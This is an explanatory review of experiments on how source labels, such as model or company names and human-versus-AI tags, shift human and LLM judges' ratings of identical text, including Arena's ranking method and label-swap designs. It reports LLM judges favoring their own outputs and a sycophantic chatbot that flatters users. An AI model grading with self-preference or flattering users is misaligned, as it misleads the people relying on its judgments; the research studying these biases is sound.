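# Effects of knowing a response's source model on human and LLM judges' ratings

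## How a model's identity reaches a judge, and how its effect is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write answers that seldom have one correct form, so developers and researchers compare models by asking a judge to evaluate their answers. The judge is sometimes a person and often an LLM judge, a second language model that receives the question, the response and grading instructions. Either kind of judge may have information about which model wrote the response, and that information, right or wrong, can change the rating even when the text stays the same.

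A response's source model is the model that wrote it. A source label is any statement, true or false, that tells the judge who or what wrote the response. The label effect is how much the label changes the rating when the text stays the same. This effect matters because companies use public rankings based on these ratings to pick products, and developers train new models on the ratings. If judges rate a response higher because its label names a famous model, the ranking partly reflects how well known the model is.

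### Judges and formats

Paid experts are the slowest and most expensive judges. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on professional work, such as slide decks and spreadsheets, from 44 occupations. Experts from the relevant occupation ranked two or more pieces of work with no names on them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

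Public voters are unpaid and choose their own questions. The best-known voting site is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed LMArena. Arena argues that the lack of payment is a strength because people then vote out of interest. Not paying voters also means that nobody trains them or gives them a common standard.

LLM judges are the cheapest kind of judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as humans agreed with each other. LLM judges now often do work that experts used to do. For instance, in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite blindly compared AI and expert work on GDPval tasks and matched human experts' decisions in 23 of 32 cases.

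Any of these judges can give an absolute score (one response rated on a scale, say 1 to 7), a pairwise choice (the better of two, usually with ties allowed) or a ranking of several responses. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) brings together data in all three formats. The format affects what an experiment on source labels can detect.

An absolute score depends on the judge's standard, which can change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of votes that called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. Experimenters therefore have to collect labeled and unlabeled scores in the same period, or they could mistake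 a rising standard for an effect of the label.

Rating scales also differ in how small a shift they can detect. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges rate the same 15,406 responses using five scoring formats. On a 0–100 scale, the judges gave multiples of five between 75% and nearly 100% of the time, and the scale distinguished responses only as finely as one with 7 to 12 equally used levels. With an accept-or-reject verdict, responses tied for the top score on 77–78% of prompts. A source label that changes a judge's assessment by the equivalent of two points out of 100 might therefore leave most individual scores unchanged and show an effect only in the average over many responses, if at all.

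Pairwise choices don't require a judge to remember a standard, but LLM judges often favor the response in a particular position. Gondara and colleagues had three judges compare responses with exact copies. Two judges returned a tie at least 95% of the time. The third, Nvidia's Nemotron, did so only 42% of the time and on average favored whichever copy came first. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) also found that features unrelated to quality flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of absolute scores. A model's name is also unrelated to quality, so a label effect measured in one format may not carry over to the other.

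### Labels, self-naming and style

Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames before sending work to their experts, and listed the remaining clues in a footnote. xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person. The researchers left style and content unchanged to preserve the samples, and they conceded that experts may still have identified the models.

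Their footnote covers all three ways a model's identity can reach a judge. A label can identify the model, in a filename, a heading over a chat window or a line of the grading prompt. The response can name its model or the company behind it. The judge can also infer the source from style, meaning word choice, length, layout and habits such as frequent use of bullet points.

Hiding names removes the label but leaves self-naming and style. Self-naming is easier to handle, since an experimenter can search the responses for the names of models and companies, although the search finds only the words on its list. Style is harder because it is part of what the judge assesses, and rewriting a response in neutral prose may make it better or worse. A model can also be identifiable without writing any prose. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues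 (2026) had ten LLMs each pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so that no model wrote any of the text. A simple classifier still identified the right model for 50.7% of the selections, against 10% by chance.

A guess about the source can affect a rating even if it is wrong. A voter who mistakes a Gemini answer for one of Claude's will apply their opinion of Claude to it. A reader may also vote for Claude repeatedly because they like short paragraphs and a first-person voice, without any idea which model wrote the answers. In that case hiding the name has worked, and the votes reflect taste. Vote totals alone cannot distinguish these votes from votes based on a guess about the source.

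An LLM judge may also be rating text in its own style. Self-recognition is an LLM's ability to tell its own text from text by others, and self-preference is its tendency to rate its own output higher than the quality warrants. Either could exist without the other, since a model might recognize its own text and still grade it fairly, or favor familiar phrasing while failing any direct test of authorship.

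A label can affect a judge's choice even if it doesn't identify the source model. Zheng and colleagues gave LLM judges pairs of very similar answers under the names "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, favored the first answer in 75.0% of cases. When the researchers renamed the assistants, that figure fell to 11.2%, and they concluded that Claude-v1 was biased toward the name "Assistant A". Experimenters who use neutral labels therefore still have to swap them between the answers.

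### From an arena vote to a ranking

Arena hides the models' names until the visitor has voted. The visitor types a prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes that A is better, B is better, the two tie, or both are bad. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who describe the site's design in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), chose pairwise votes because they thought so many strangers were very unlikely to apply the same grading rubric. The names appear immediately after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ* only votes cast before the reveal count toward the ranking.

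This is a blind condition, meaning the judge sees the responses with no source label. Arena has no matching labeled condition. It has a side-by-side mode in which visitors compare two models by name, but it keeps those votes off the leaderboard, and they could not serve as a matching condition anyway. Visitors to that mode pick the models themselves, so any difference from the blind votes might come from who chose which models and what they asked.

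To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each model $m$ gets one number, its strength $\xi_m$, and the probability that it beats another model $m'$ depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

Equal strengths give a probability of one half. A computer then searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable, and the ranking lists the models in order of strength. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, explains the details. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. It had started with the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. Most language models do not change after release, so LMSYS switched to a method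 that uses all votes at once and ignores their order. The site shows some models, chiefly new and leading ones, more often than others, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a reweighting of the votes that keeps this from distorting the scores.

Arena publishes the strengths on the scale used for chess ratings, where a model rated $R$ beats a model rated $R'$ with probability $1/(1 + 10^{(R' - R)/400})$. In September 2026, Arena rated Claude Fable 5 at 1,506 and Mistral Small, a far smaller model, at 1,274. With this 232-point gap, Fable should win about $1/(1 + 10^{-232/400}) \approx 79\%$ of votes between the two, counting a tie as half a win for each.

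The gaps near the top are much narrower. Arena (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on November 22, 2026, with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's best entry, Claude Opus 5.5, fifth with 1,507. By the same formula, a 20-point lead corresponds to a 53% chance of winning. If voters could recognize the two companies' models, a preference for one company that changed three votes in a hundred would be enough to erase the difference. The ranking drew on more than 9.2 million votes, but more votes reduce only random error, not a bias that many voters share.

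### Separating the label from the text

Bias was already hard to tell from quality in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues raised the possibility that LLM judges favor their own answers, which they called self-enhancement bias. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human judges gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher win rate. But GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, the judges also favored some other models, and there was little data. Zheng and colleagues left the question open and noted that a controlled study would be hard because it is difficult to rewrite a response in another model's style without changing its quality.

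A response's label is far easier to change than its style. An experimenter can show the same text with no name (the blind condition), with the name of the model that wrote it (the true-label condition) or with the name of another model (the false-label condition). Because only the label differs, any systematic difference between the ratings comes from the label.

True labels alone are not enough. Suppose that judges give model X's text an average of 7.0 and model Y's text 6.0, with the correct name on each. X may write better than Y, or the judges may think more highly of X's name, or both. Collecting more ratings does not help, because every text by X also carries X's name, and a thousand further ratings only measure the same mixture more precisely. False labels break the link between name and text. In this invented example, the experimenter has also shown each text under the other model's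 name:

| | Label: X | Label: Y |
|---|---|---|
| Text by X | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Text by Y | 6.6 | 6.0 |

Each row shows the same text under two labels. X's text scores 0.6 lower when labeled as Y's (7.0 − 6.4), and Y's text scores 0.6 higher when labeled as X's (6.6 − 6.0), so the label effect is 0.6. Each column compares the two texts under the same label. X's text scores 0.4 higher in both columns (7.0 − 6.6 and 6.4 − 6.0), which is the source effect. The scores under true labels, 7.0 and 6.0, lie on the diagonal and differ in both text and label, so their gap of 1.0 is the sum of the two effects. Reading that gap as a difference in quality would make X's advantage seem 2.5 times its actual size. When both labels are false, Y's text scores higher than X's, 6.6 to 6.4.

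Researchers usually estimate these quantities with a regression. Chae and colleagues fit one of this form, along with terms that allow for strict and lenient judges and for repeated ratings of the same item:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_L \cdot \text{label} + \beta_A \cdot \text{actual} + \beta_{LA} \cdot (\text{label} \times \text{actual})$$

If X counts as 1 and Y as 0, both for the label and for the actual source, the invented scores give $\beta_0 = 6.0$, $\beta_L = 0.6$, $\beta_A = 0.4$ and $\beta_{LA} = 0$. The last term is zero because X's name adds the same number of points to both texts. If Y's text had scored only 6.2 under X's name, the name would have added 0.6 points to X's text and 0.2 to Y's, and a single figure for the label effect would not have shown this difference. For pairwise choices, the experimenter can use the same design by swapping the two names between the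 answers and counting how many verdicts change.

The four scores in the table show that a text scores 0.6 points higher under X's name than under Y's, but not whether X's name raises scores, Y's name lowers them, or both. A blind score, given to the same text with no name on it, shows which. If X's text scores 6.4 blind, Y's name has no effect and X's name raises the score by 0.6. If it scores 7.0, X's name has no effect and Y's name lowers the score by 0.6. A blind score in between means that both names have an effect. Chae and colleagues used blind scores as their baseline for this purpose.

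When the judge is an LLM, real model names introduce another confound. If Claude, acting as a judge, gives higher scores to texts labeled "Claude", the cause could be self-preference or Claude's reputation in the judge's training data. If it is reputation, other judges might raise the score as well. To exclude reputation, Chae and colleagues named no models and told the judge only that an item was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Each of the ten judges scored 40 pairs, made up of one of its own selections and one by another model, which it had earlier rated almost equally in the blind condition. Every selection appeared three times under each label, for 4,800 ratings in all. Matching the pairs deliberately pushes the source effect toward zero, so the experiment can measure the label's effect but cannot show which model chose better.

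Even in a full design with false labels, a source effect includes everything that differs between the two texts, not only quality. If judges can recognize X by its style, part of the 0.4 in the example could reflect X's reputation. Recognition can also weaken a false label. A judge who reads "I'm Grok" in a response labeled ChatGPT, or who knows Grok's style, may disregard the label, and the experiment will then understate the effect of a believable label. To find out how often the false label failed, the experimenter can ask human judges afterwards which model they thought had written each response.

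## Experiments that tell people which system wrote an answer

The most direct test of how a company's name affects people's ratings would show the same answer to randomly assigned groups, labeled as ChatGPT's for one group and as Claude's, Gemini's or DeepSeek's for the others. No such experiment appears to have been published. Researchers have instead varied how good people believe a model is, which country they think it comes from, or whether they think a person or a machine wrote the text. In most of these experiments, the source label changed what people said about the system or the writing, but it less often changed their opinion on the subject discussed.

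### Advertised quality as a placebo

Some patients feel better after taking a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient, because they expect it to work. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) describes several experiments that found similar effects in software. Players of a computer game had a better experience when Denisova and Cairns led them to expect an AI that adapted to them, even when the AI did not adapt. Vaccaro and colleagues found that social media users were more satisfied with their news feeds when they had a setting to control them, whether or not the setting worked. Kosch and colleagues told some people that the system helping them with a word puzzle was adaptive and told others that it was not. The system never adapted, but people who believed it was adaptive expected more from it.

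Klesel and Messer looked for the same effect with language models. They offered 365 British workers two versions of a fictional model called Gregale, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both versions ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The invented name kept people's opinions of real companies out of the experiment. Nearly half also saw an energy label for each version, similar to those on appliances in the European Union. The five-star version was labeled F and the three-star version B.

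The experiment was mainly about the energy label. Of the people who saw it, 39.3% chose the three-star version, compared with 4.7% of those who saw only the stars. Within the energy-label group, Klesel and Messer compared the ratings of the 105 people who chose five stars with those of the 68 who chose three. Median satisfaction was 6.00 among those who chose five stars and 5.33 among those who chose three, and median perceived quality was 5.33 and 5.00. Both differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Since the same model wrote all the answers, Klesel and Messer attribute the differences to a placebo effect.

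However, the participants picked their own version, so this comparison is not randomized. People who chose the greener version may have differed from the others beforehand, for instance by being less keen on AI and likely to give any chatbot a lower score. The regression results suggest at least one such difference, because people in the energy-label group with stronger environmental attitudes were more likely to choose three stars. The three-star version also had the better energy grade, so the lower ratings could come from a belief that green products work less well. To rule out these explanations, the researchers would have had to assign the versions at random and vary the stars without varying the energy grade.

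*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) randomized the description and used real model names. Each of its 162 American participants worked with one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Participants first read a web page that gave a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page did not always describe the model they were about to use, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read about GPT-5, or the reverse. The researchers paired every model with every description in its family and assigned nine people to each pairing. A third of the participants therefore read a true description, a third used a weaker model than the one described (an oversold model) and a third used a stronger one (an undersold model).

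The description changed people's impressions before they used the model. On a seven-point scale of perceived intelligence, oversold models averaged 5.46, accurately described models 5.33 and undersold models 4.79. A five-point scale of usefulness and ease of use showed the same order with smaller gaps. Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and turn sets of letters into funny acronyms. Afterwards, ratings had fallen for oversold models and risen for undersold ones, which brought them closer together. People revised their ratings more when the description had been less accurate, but Morabito and colleagues report that a gap remained.

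There was no sign that the description changed the quality of the work. GPT-5 scored each finished product against a rubric, and the scores rose by 0.44 standard deviations for each step up in the real model's tier. Scores were only 0.14 standard deviations higher when the model was oversold than when it was described accurately, and this difference was not statistically significant. The description did change how people worked, most clearly on the acronym task. People with an oversold model sent more messages, but shorter ones, and submitted acronyms closer to the model's own wording. People with an undersold model wrote longer messages and treated the model more like a collaborator. The effect may have been stronger on this task because the task was open-ended, or because it always came last and the effect had built up over the session.

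Morabito and colleagues also looked at what predicted a change in someone's impression of the model. The best predictors were whether the model had met the person's expectations and whether the person had become more confident about working with it. The quality of the work did not predict a change. They conclude that user ratings, including the preference data behind public leaderboards, measure how well users' expectations were managed at least as much as they measure the model.

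That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Expectations, confidence and impressions are all self-reports, so a person who enjoyed the session could have given high marks on all three. The quality scores were also noisy, which can hide a real link between quality and impressions. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. Besides, Arena voters don't know which model wrote each answer when they vote.

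The experiment also compared models within a family, so it shows what happens when people read about GPT-5 instead of GPT-3.5, but provides little evidence about rival brands such as Claude and GPT. The web page showed scores along with the model's name, and the scores alone might have produced the effect. Participants wrote their own prompts, so they rated a whole session with a model, and no two of them saw the same text.

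### Real brand names

The closest thing to a test of rival brands is a survey experiment on political fact-checking with 1,592 Americans, reported in *@Grok Is This True?* by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand. The paper also studies requests on the social network X, where users can ask xAI's Grok or a bot from the AI search company Perplexity whether a post is true. In the experiment, reading an AI fact-check changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew which model had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity.

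If Grok's name makes a fact-check more convincing to one party and less convincing to the other, the two changes can cancel out and leave an average label effect near zero. An experiment on brand names therefore has to consider who the raters are and what they already think of the company. The contrast between Grok and Perplexity is harder to interpret because the two bots write different things. Their verdicts agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both had checked for users of X.

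Brand experiments may be scarce partly because researchers who compare AI products usually want to remove the name's influence. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), 117 Americans rated texts by four models and stated how much they would pay for them, without seeing the providers' names. Hiding the names makes sense if the aim is to value the text itself, but the study therefore cannot show how much more people would pay for the same text from a famous company.

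Surveys can ask about real brands, but they provide weaker evidence than experiments. In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) asked 405 people in mainland China about their trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT. People with more trust in institutions had more affective trust in domestic AI, meaning they felt an emotional bond with it and believed it had good intentions. The domestic advantage was weaker among people with less institutional trust.

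These respondents did not rate identical answers and were not randomly assigned a brand. Their trust in DeepSeek could come from its name, the answers it had given them or its ease of use, since people in mainland China often need a virtual private network to reach ChatGPT. The sample also included only people who had recently used both a domestic and a foreign AI product. A survey like this can establish that a brand has a reputation, which a label effect requires, but it cannot show how much ratings would change if the same answer carried a different name.

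### Human or machine

Researchers have more often tested whether people rate a text differently when they think a machine wrote it. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used blind, true-label and false-label conditions. They took 30 passages from an English translation of *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells an anecdote about a bus ride in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version better matched the style. A second experiment used 14 models as both judges and writers.

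The table shows how often the judges chose the AI's version over Queneau's.

| Judges | Blind | True labels | False labels | False minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 AI models, texts by 14 models | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

When people did not know who wrote the texts, they slightly preferred the AI's version. Its lead disappeared when the texts were correctly labeled and grew when the labels were reversed. The 13.7-point difference comes from swapping both labels at once, so it cannot show whether readers were rewarding the text labeled human or marking down the text labeled AI.

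One label named Queneau and his translator, and the other described the text as "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Some of the 13.7 points may therefore reflect readers' deference to a published author, and they might have cared less about an unknown human. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias when they repeated the test with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but they ran the repeat only with the AI models.

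One exercise was a lipogram, a text that has to avoid a particular letter, in this case "e". GPT-4's version used the letter nine times. When people knew that an AI had written this version, 12 of 31 chose it, compared with 6 of 33 when it was labelled as human. The groups are small, so the drop may be due to chance, but people clearly did not become more forgiving when they thought that a human had broken the rule. The AI models did, choosing the same text 29% of the time under its true label and 64% of the time under the human one.

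The AI models also had to explain their choices, and their reasons changed with the labels. In an exercise in Cockney dialect, they chose GPT-4's version 23% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 90% of the time when it was labeled as human. Claude 3.5 Haiku praised Queneau's version for its commitment to the accent when the labels were correct, while Claude Sonnet 4 called the same version "nearly incomprehensible" when they were reversed. All 13 models had a larger bias than the human average. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned a human prejudice from their training data, which would explain the direction of the bias but not why it was 2.5 times as large as in humans.

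Labels also affect how people rate answers to everyday questions. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It’s AI* (2025), participants read human and AI answers to popular questions, and half learned which was which. People tended to prefer the AI's answers, but the preference shrank significantly when they knew the source. *How Do People Perceive AI-Generated Content?*, a summary of what appears to be the same experiment by HSE, a Russian university, mentions answers by ChatGPT, Claude and other models and reports that the bias against AI was especially strong among software developers.

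Sun, Ma and colleagues varied the source of health information and its label separately in a survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40. People trusted text by an LLM more than text by a human, but they trusted text labeled as human more than text labeled as AI. If all the labels had been true, these two effects would have worked against each other and made the difference in trust look smaller.

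### Labels and persuasion

Other experiments measure whether a message changes the reader's mind, and in these, labels have mostly had little effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes, and gave one message to each of 1,601 Americans. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. About nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it.

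On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. This gain was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label and 0.11 points larger than with no label, but neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Among older participants, however, messages labeled as AI-written were about three points less persuasive than those labeled as human-written.

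A null result is informative only if the study could have detected an effect large enough to matter. The 95% confidence interval for the AI label against no label runs from −1.73 to 1.96 points, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of more than about 18% of the average gain. The comparison with the human label is less conclusive because its interval extends to −2.89 points, or about 30% of the gain.

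Boissin, Costello and Alonso found a similar result for conversations. They had an LLM argue against conspiracy theories and other unfounded claims that people believed, and introduced it to some as an AI tool and to others as a human expert. People became less confident in these beliefs, and how the LLM was introduced made no significant difference to the size of the drop.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested whether people resist an AI from a rival country. They introduced a chatbot to 403 Americans either as DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or as ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's view on government surveillance or social media. Before the conversation, human-like trust (trust in the model's benevolence and integrity) was modestly lower for the model presented as Chinese,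 by 0.26 standard deviations. Trust in competence did not differ between the two.

After three rounds of debate, participants' average agreement with the chatbot's side had risen from 25 to 36 on a 100-point scale, where 100 meant full agreement. The model's supposed nationality made no significant difference to this change, even though Liu and colleagues had excluded people who could not recall the model's name or country. An equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect above a chosen size, ruled out differences of 0.28 standard deviations or more. Only 10 of the participants' 1,209 messages disparaged the AI or its origin, and the rate was about the same for the Chinese and American labels.

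*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. Some saw no banner above the chat, some read only that the chatbot was an AI, and others read a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. As the title states, the labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

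DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that warning people about ChatGPT's political bias made it less persuasive. They had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. People who saw it changed their minds 28% less than people who had seen no message, and the share who gave up the misconception entirely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who saw the warning also wrote more and argued more, so it seems to have made them resist the chatbot rather than ignore it.

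Although an AI label made literary prose less appealing, it can also make people more open to an opposing argument. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which everyone read the same message opposing their own position on an issue such as vaccination. People were more receptive when they believed an AI had written it.

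### Why ratings may change more readily than opinions

When people rate their satisfaction with a chatbot or their trust in it, they are judging the system, so a label gives them relevant information. Someone who has read five of its answers knows little about how good the next five hundred will be, and can reasonably give some weight to a name or a star rating. People forming an opinion on student-athletes' pay, however, can directly judge the arguments in front of them. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels may have especially little effect on how people judge AI-written messages, because these messages rely on evidence and logic, which people tend to find credible whoever presents them.

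Liu and colleagues offer a related explanation. Their participants doubted the Chinese model's intentions but not its competence. People who think of a chatbot mainly as a tool may care about whether it works and ignore whose interests it serves.

If people rely on labels for what they cannot judge themselves, labels should matter most when the text is hard to check. The lipogram fits this idea, since anyone can look for the letter "e". DiGiuseppe and Robison's result fits too, because readers have to take many economic claims on trust, and a warning about party bias gives them a reason to doubt those claims. The warning about sycophancy fits less well, because it also gave people a reason for doubt, yet the chatbot influenced them as much as before. They may have been less inclined to argue with a chatbot that agreed with them.

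The timing of the questions may explain part of the contrast. Liu and colleagues asked about trust before the conversation, when participants had little besides the label to judge by, and measured the change in opinion afterwards. They also asked after the conversation how objective the chatbot had been, and the label made no significant difference to the answers. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, ratings of oversold and undersold models also moved closer together as participants used them. Labels may affect early judgments more than later ones, whatever the question.

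The contrast is also less certain than the separate results suggest. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the label changed human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations, while the equivalence test on opinions ruled out only effects of 0.28 or more. That test therefore did not rule out an effect on opinions as large as the one on trust, although a separate analysis of the positions people took during the chat ruled out effects of 0.20 or more. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning reduced the change in people's opinions by about 0.24 standard deviations, judging by the averages they report. This effect was smaller than the warning's effect on ratings of ChatGPT's persuasiveness, which fell by 0.31, but larger than its effect on general trust in AI chatbots, which fell by 0.10.

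People who grade AI answers are usually asked which response is better, not whether it changed their minds, so the null results on persuasion are weak evidence that brand names don't affect grades. The effect may depend on what the grader assesses. Labels changed people's choices between literary passages, but they had no significant effect on accuracy ratings in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment. A brand name might likewise matter more to someone grading an essay's style than to someone checking a calculation. Researchers could test this by putting rival brand names on identical answers and asking some people to grade them for style and others for accuracy.

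## Experiments that show LLM judges a model name

Researchers have shown LLM judges identical text labeled with rival companies' names, but have not yet done the same experiment with people. It is much easier with LLMs because a judge that starts a new conversation for every text doesn't remember seeing the text before, so a researcher can present it under every name and repeat the test thousands of times. The published results range from average changes of a few hundredths of a point on a 10-point scale to changes of 50 percentage points in how often a judge picks a response.

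### Names on blog posts

The largest swings come from *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025). ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a 200-word blog post for each of ten titles. All three models then judged all 30 posts with no names, with the true names and with two sets of false names. In one false set, ChatGPT's posts carried Gemini's name, Gemini's carried Claude's and Claude's carried ChatGPT's. The other rotated the names the opposite way, so across the true and false sets every post appeared once under each name. The judges picked the best post for each title and rated every post from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

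Judges picked a post more often under Claude's name and less often under Gemini's. Claude picked its own posts 46.7% of the time with no names, 60% under its own name, 54.2% under ChatGPT's and 18.5% under Gemini's. Gemini picked its own posts 45.3% of the time with no names, but only 11.3% under its own name and 51.4% under Claude's. Without names, ChatGPT and Claude gave Gemini's posts only 7–12% of their votes. With the true names shown, ChatGPT gave those posts 1.3% and Claude gave them none.

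The ratings moved in the same direction but by less, at most 12 points after conversion to a 100-point scale. Posts labeled as Claude's scored up to 89 for coherence, and posts labeled as Gemini's scored between 77 and 82. The names affected informativeness scores the most and conciseness scores hardly at all, perhaps because a judge can see how long a post is.

In Saraf and colleagues' main examples from the first set of false labels, Gemini favored posts labeled as Claude's, and Claude favored posts labeled as ChatGPT's. Each judge had written the posts it favored, so it may have been favoring its own writing, the name on it or both. These examples don't support the paper's claim that judges favored posts they believed to be their own.

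The small selection of texts is a more serious limit. One vote on each of the ten titles would produce only multiples of 10%, so percentages such as 45.3% imply that the judges voted on each title repeatedly. Repeated votes make the result more precise for those ten titles but add no evidence about other topics, longer texts or answers that a judge can check for errors. The posts were also short and came from the same prompt, so the judges may have had little except the names to distinguish them. The paper reports no significance tests or confidence intervals.

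The researchers also changed all three names at once, so when Claude's posts appeared under Gemini's name, ChatGPT's posts appeared under Claude's. Because votes for the best post add up to 100%, Claude's posts could have lost votes because of their new name or because a competitor's posts had been given a better one. The paper reports a largest swing of 50 points but doesn't specify which comparison produced it. The largest changes it does specify are about 40 points.

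### Names in a filename

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested whether a file's name, which a judge could easily come across by accident, affects an AI's assessment of the text. He did so after leading economics journals began using an AI tool in 2026 to check manuscripts. He used four texts that he had written without AI: an article on junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, an exam answer and part of a book. He made six identical copies of each text and called one "Document.md". Two of the other filenames included a person's name (Sergey or Chen), and three included a model's name (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini).

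The judges were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Popov asked them to rate the writing's quality from 0 to 10, to one decimal place, and to reply with only the number. He registered his hypotheses in advance and ran every combination of judge, text and filename 152 times, for 10,944 calls in total.

The average effects were small. Popov compared the files named after models with the plain file and Sergey's file combined. Sol scored the files named after models 0.09 points lower, Argon scored them 0.20 points lower, and Sonnet scored them 0.12 points higher.

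Popov's estimates imply that Sonnet scored both Sergey's file and the model-named files about 0.25 points higher than the plain file. Sonnet's result therefore does not mean that it preferred AI authors to human ones. The model names look favorable only because the comparison includes a file with no name. Compared with Sergey's file alone, a model's name made no difference to Sonnet's average score and lowered Sol's by 0.15 points and Argon's by 0.25.

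Popov had also predicted that judges would favor files named after their own company's model. The table shows how many more points each judge gave a text under that name than under rival models' names.

| Judge | Assignment | Book | Chess | Exam answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.03 | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.09 | −0.56 | −0.49 | +0.75 | −0.10 |
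| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

Only Argon favored its own name on average, and only slightly. Sonnet's average was −0.10, but Claude's name lowered its score for the book extract by more than half a point and raised its score for the exam answer by three quarters of a point. The effect of human names also varied by text. Argon scored the exam answer 0.24 points higher under Chen's name than under Sergey's, but the book extract 0.35 points lower.

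These differences are large compared with the differences in score between the texts. On the book extract, Sonnet's average score varied by 0.85 points depending on the filename, while its averages for the best and worst of the four texts were 1.9 points apart.

With 152 repetitions, the figures are precise for these four texts, but a judge that reverses its preference from one text to the next could have a quite different average on another four. Popov therefore ran a second study, in which an LLM from each company wrote a text for each of 30 briefs. The 90 texts included academic writing, general essays and reports. He added two filenames, one with the name Catherine and one with a version number, and collected 25,920 ratings from the same judges.

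This time all three judges scored texts lower under a model's name than under a person's name, by 0.11 to 0.13 points on average. Each judge did so in at least 26 of the 30 briefs. Own-company labels again had little effect. On texts written by its own company's model, Argon gave 0.16 points more under its own name than under its rivals' names. The other two judges gave about 0.02 points more, and Sonnet's difference was not statistically significant.

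The writing itself affected scores more than the label did. Even when the filename didn't name the model, Argon scored texts from Google's model 0.55 points higher than its general strictness and the other judges' scores would predict. Sol scored OpenAI's texts 0.34 points higher than predicted, and Sonnet scored Anthropic's 0.28 points lower.

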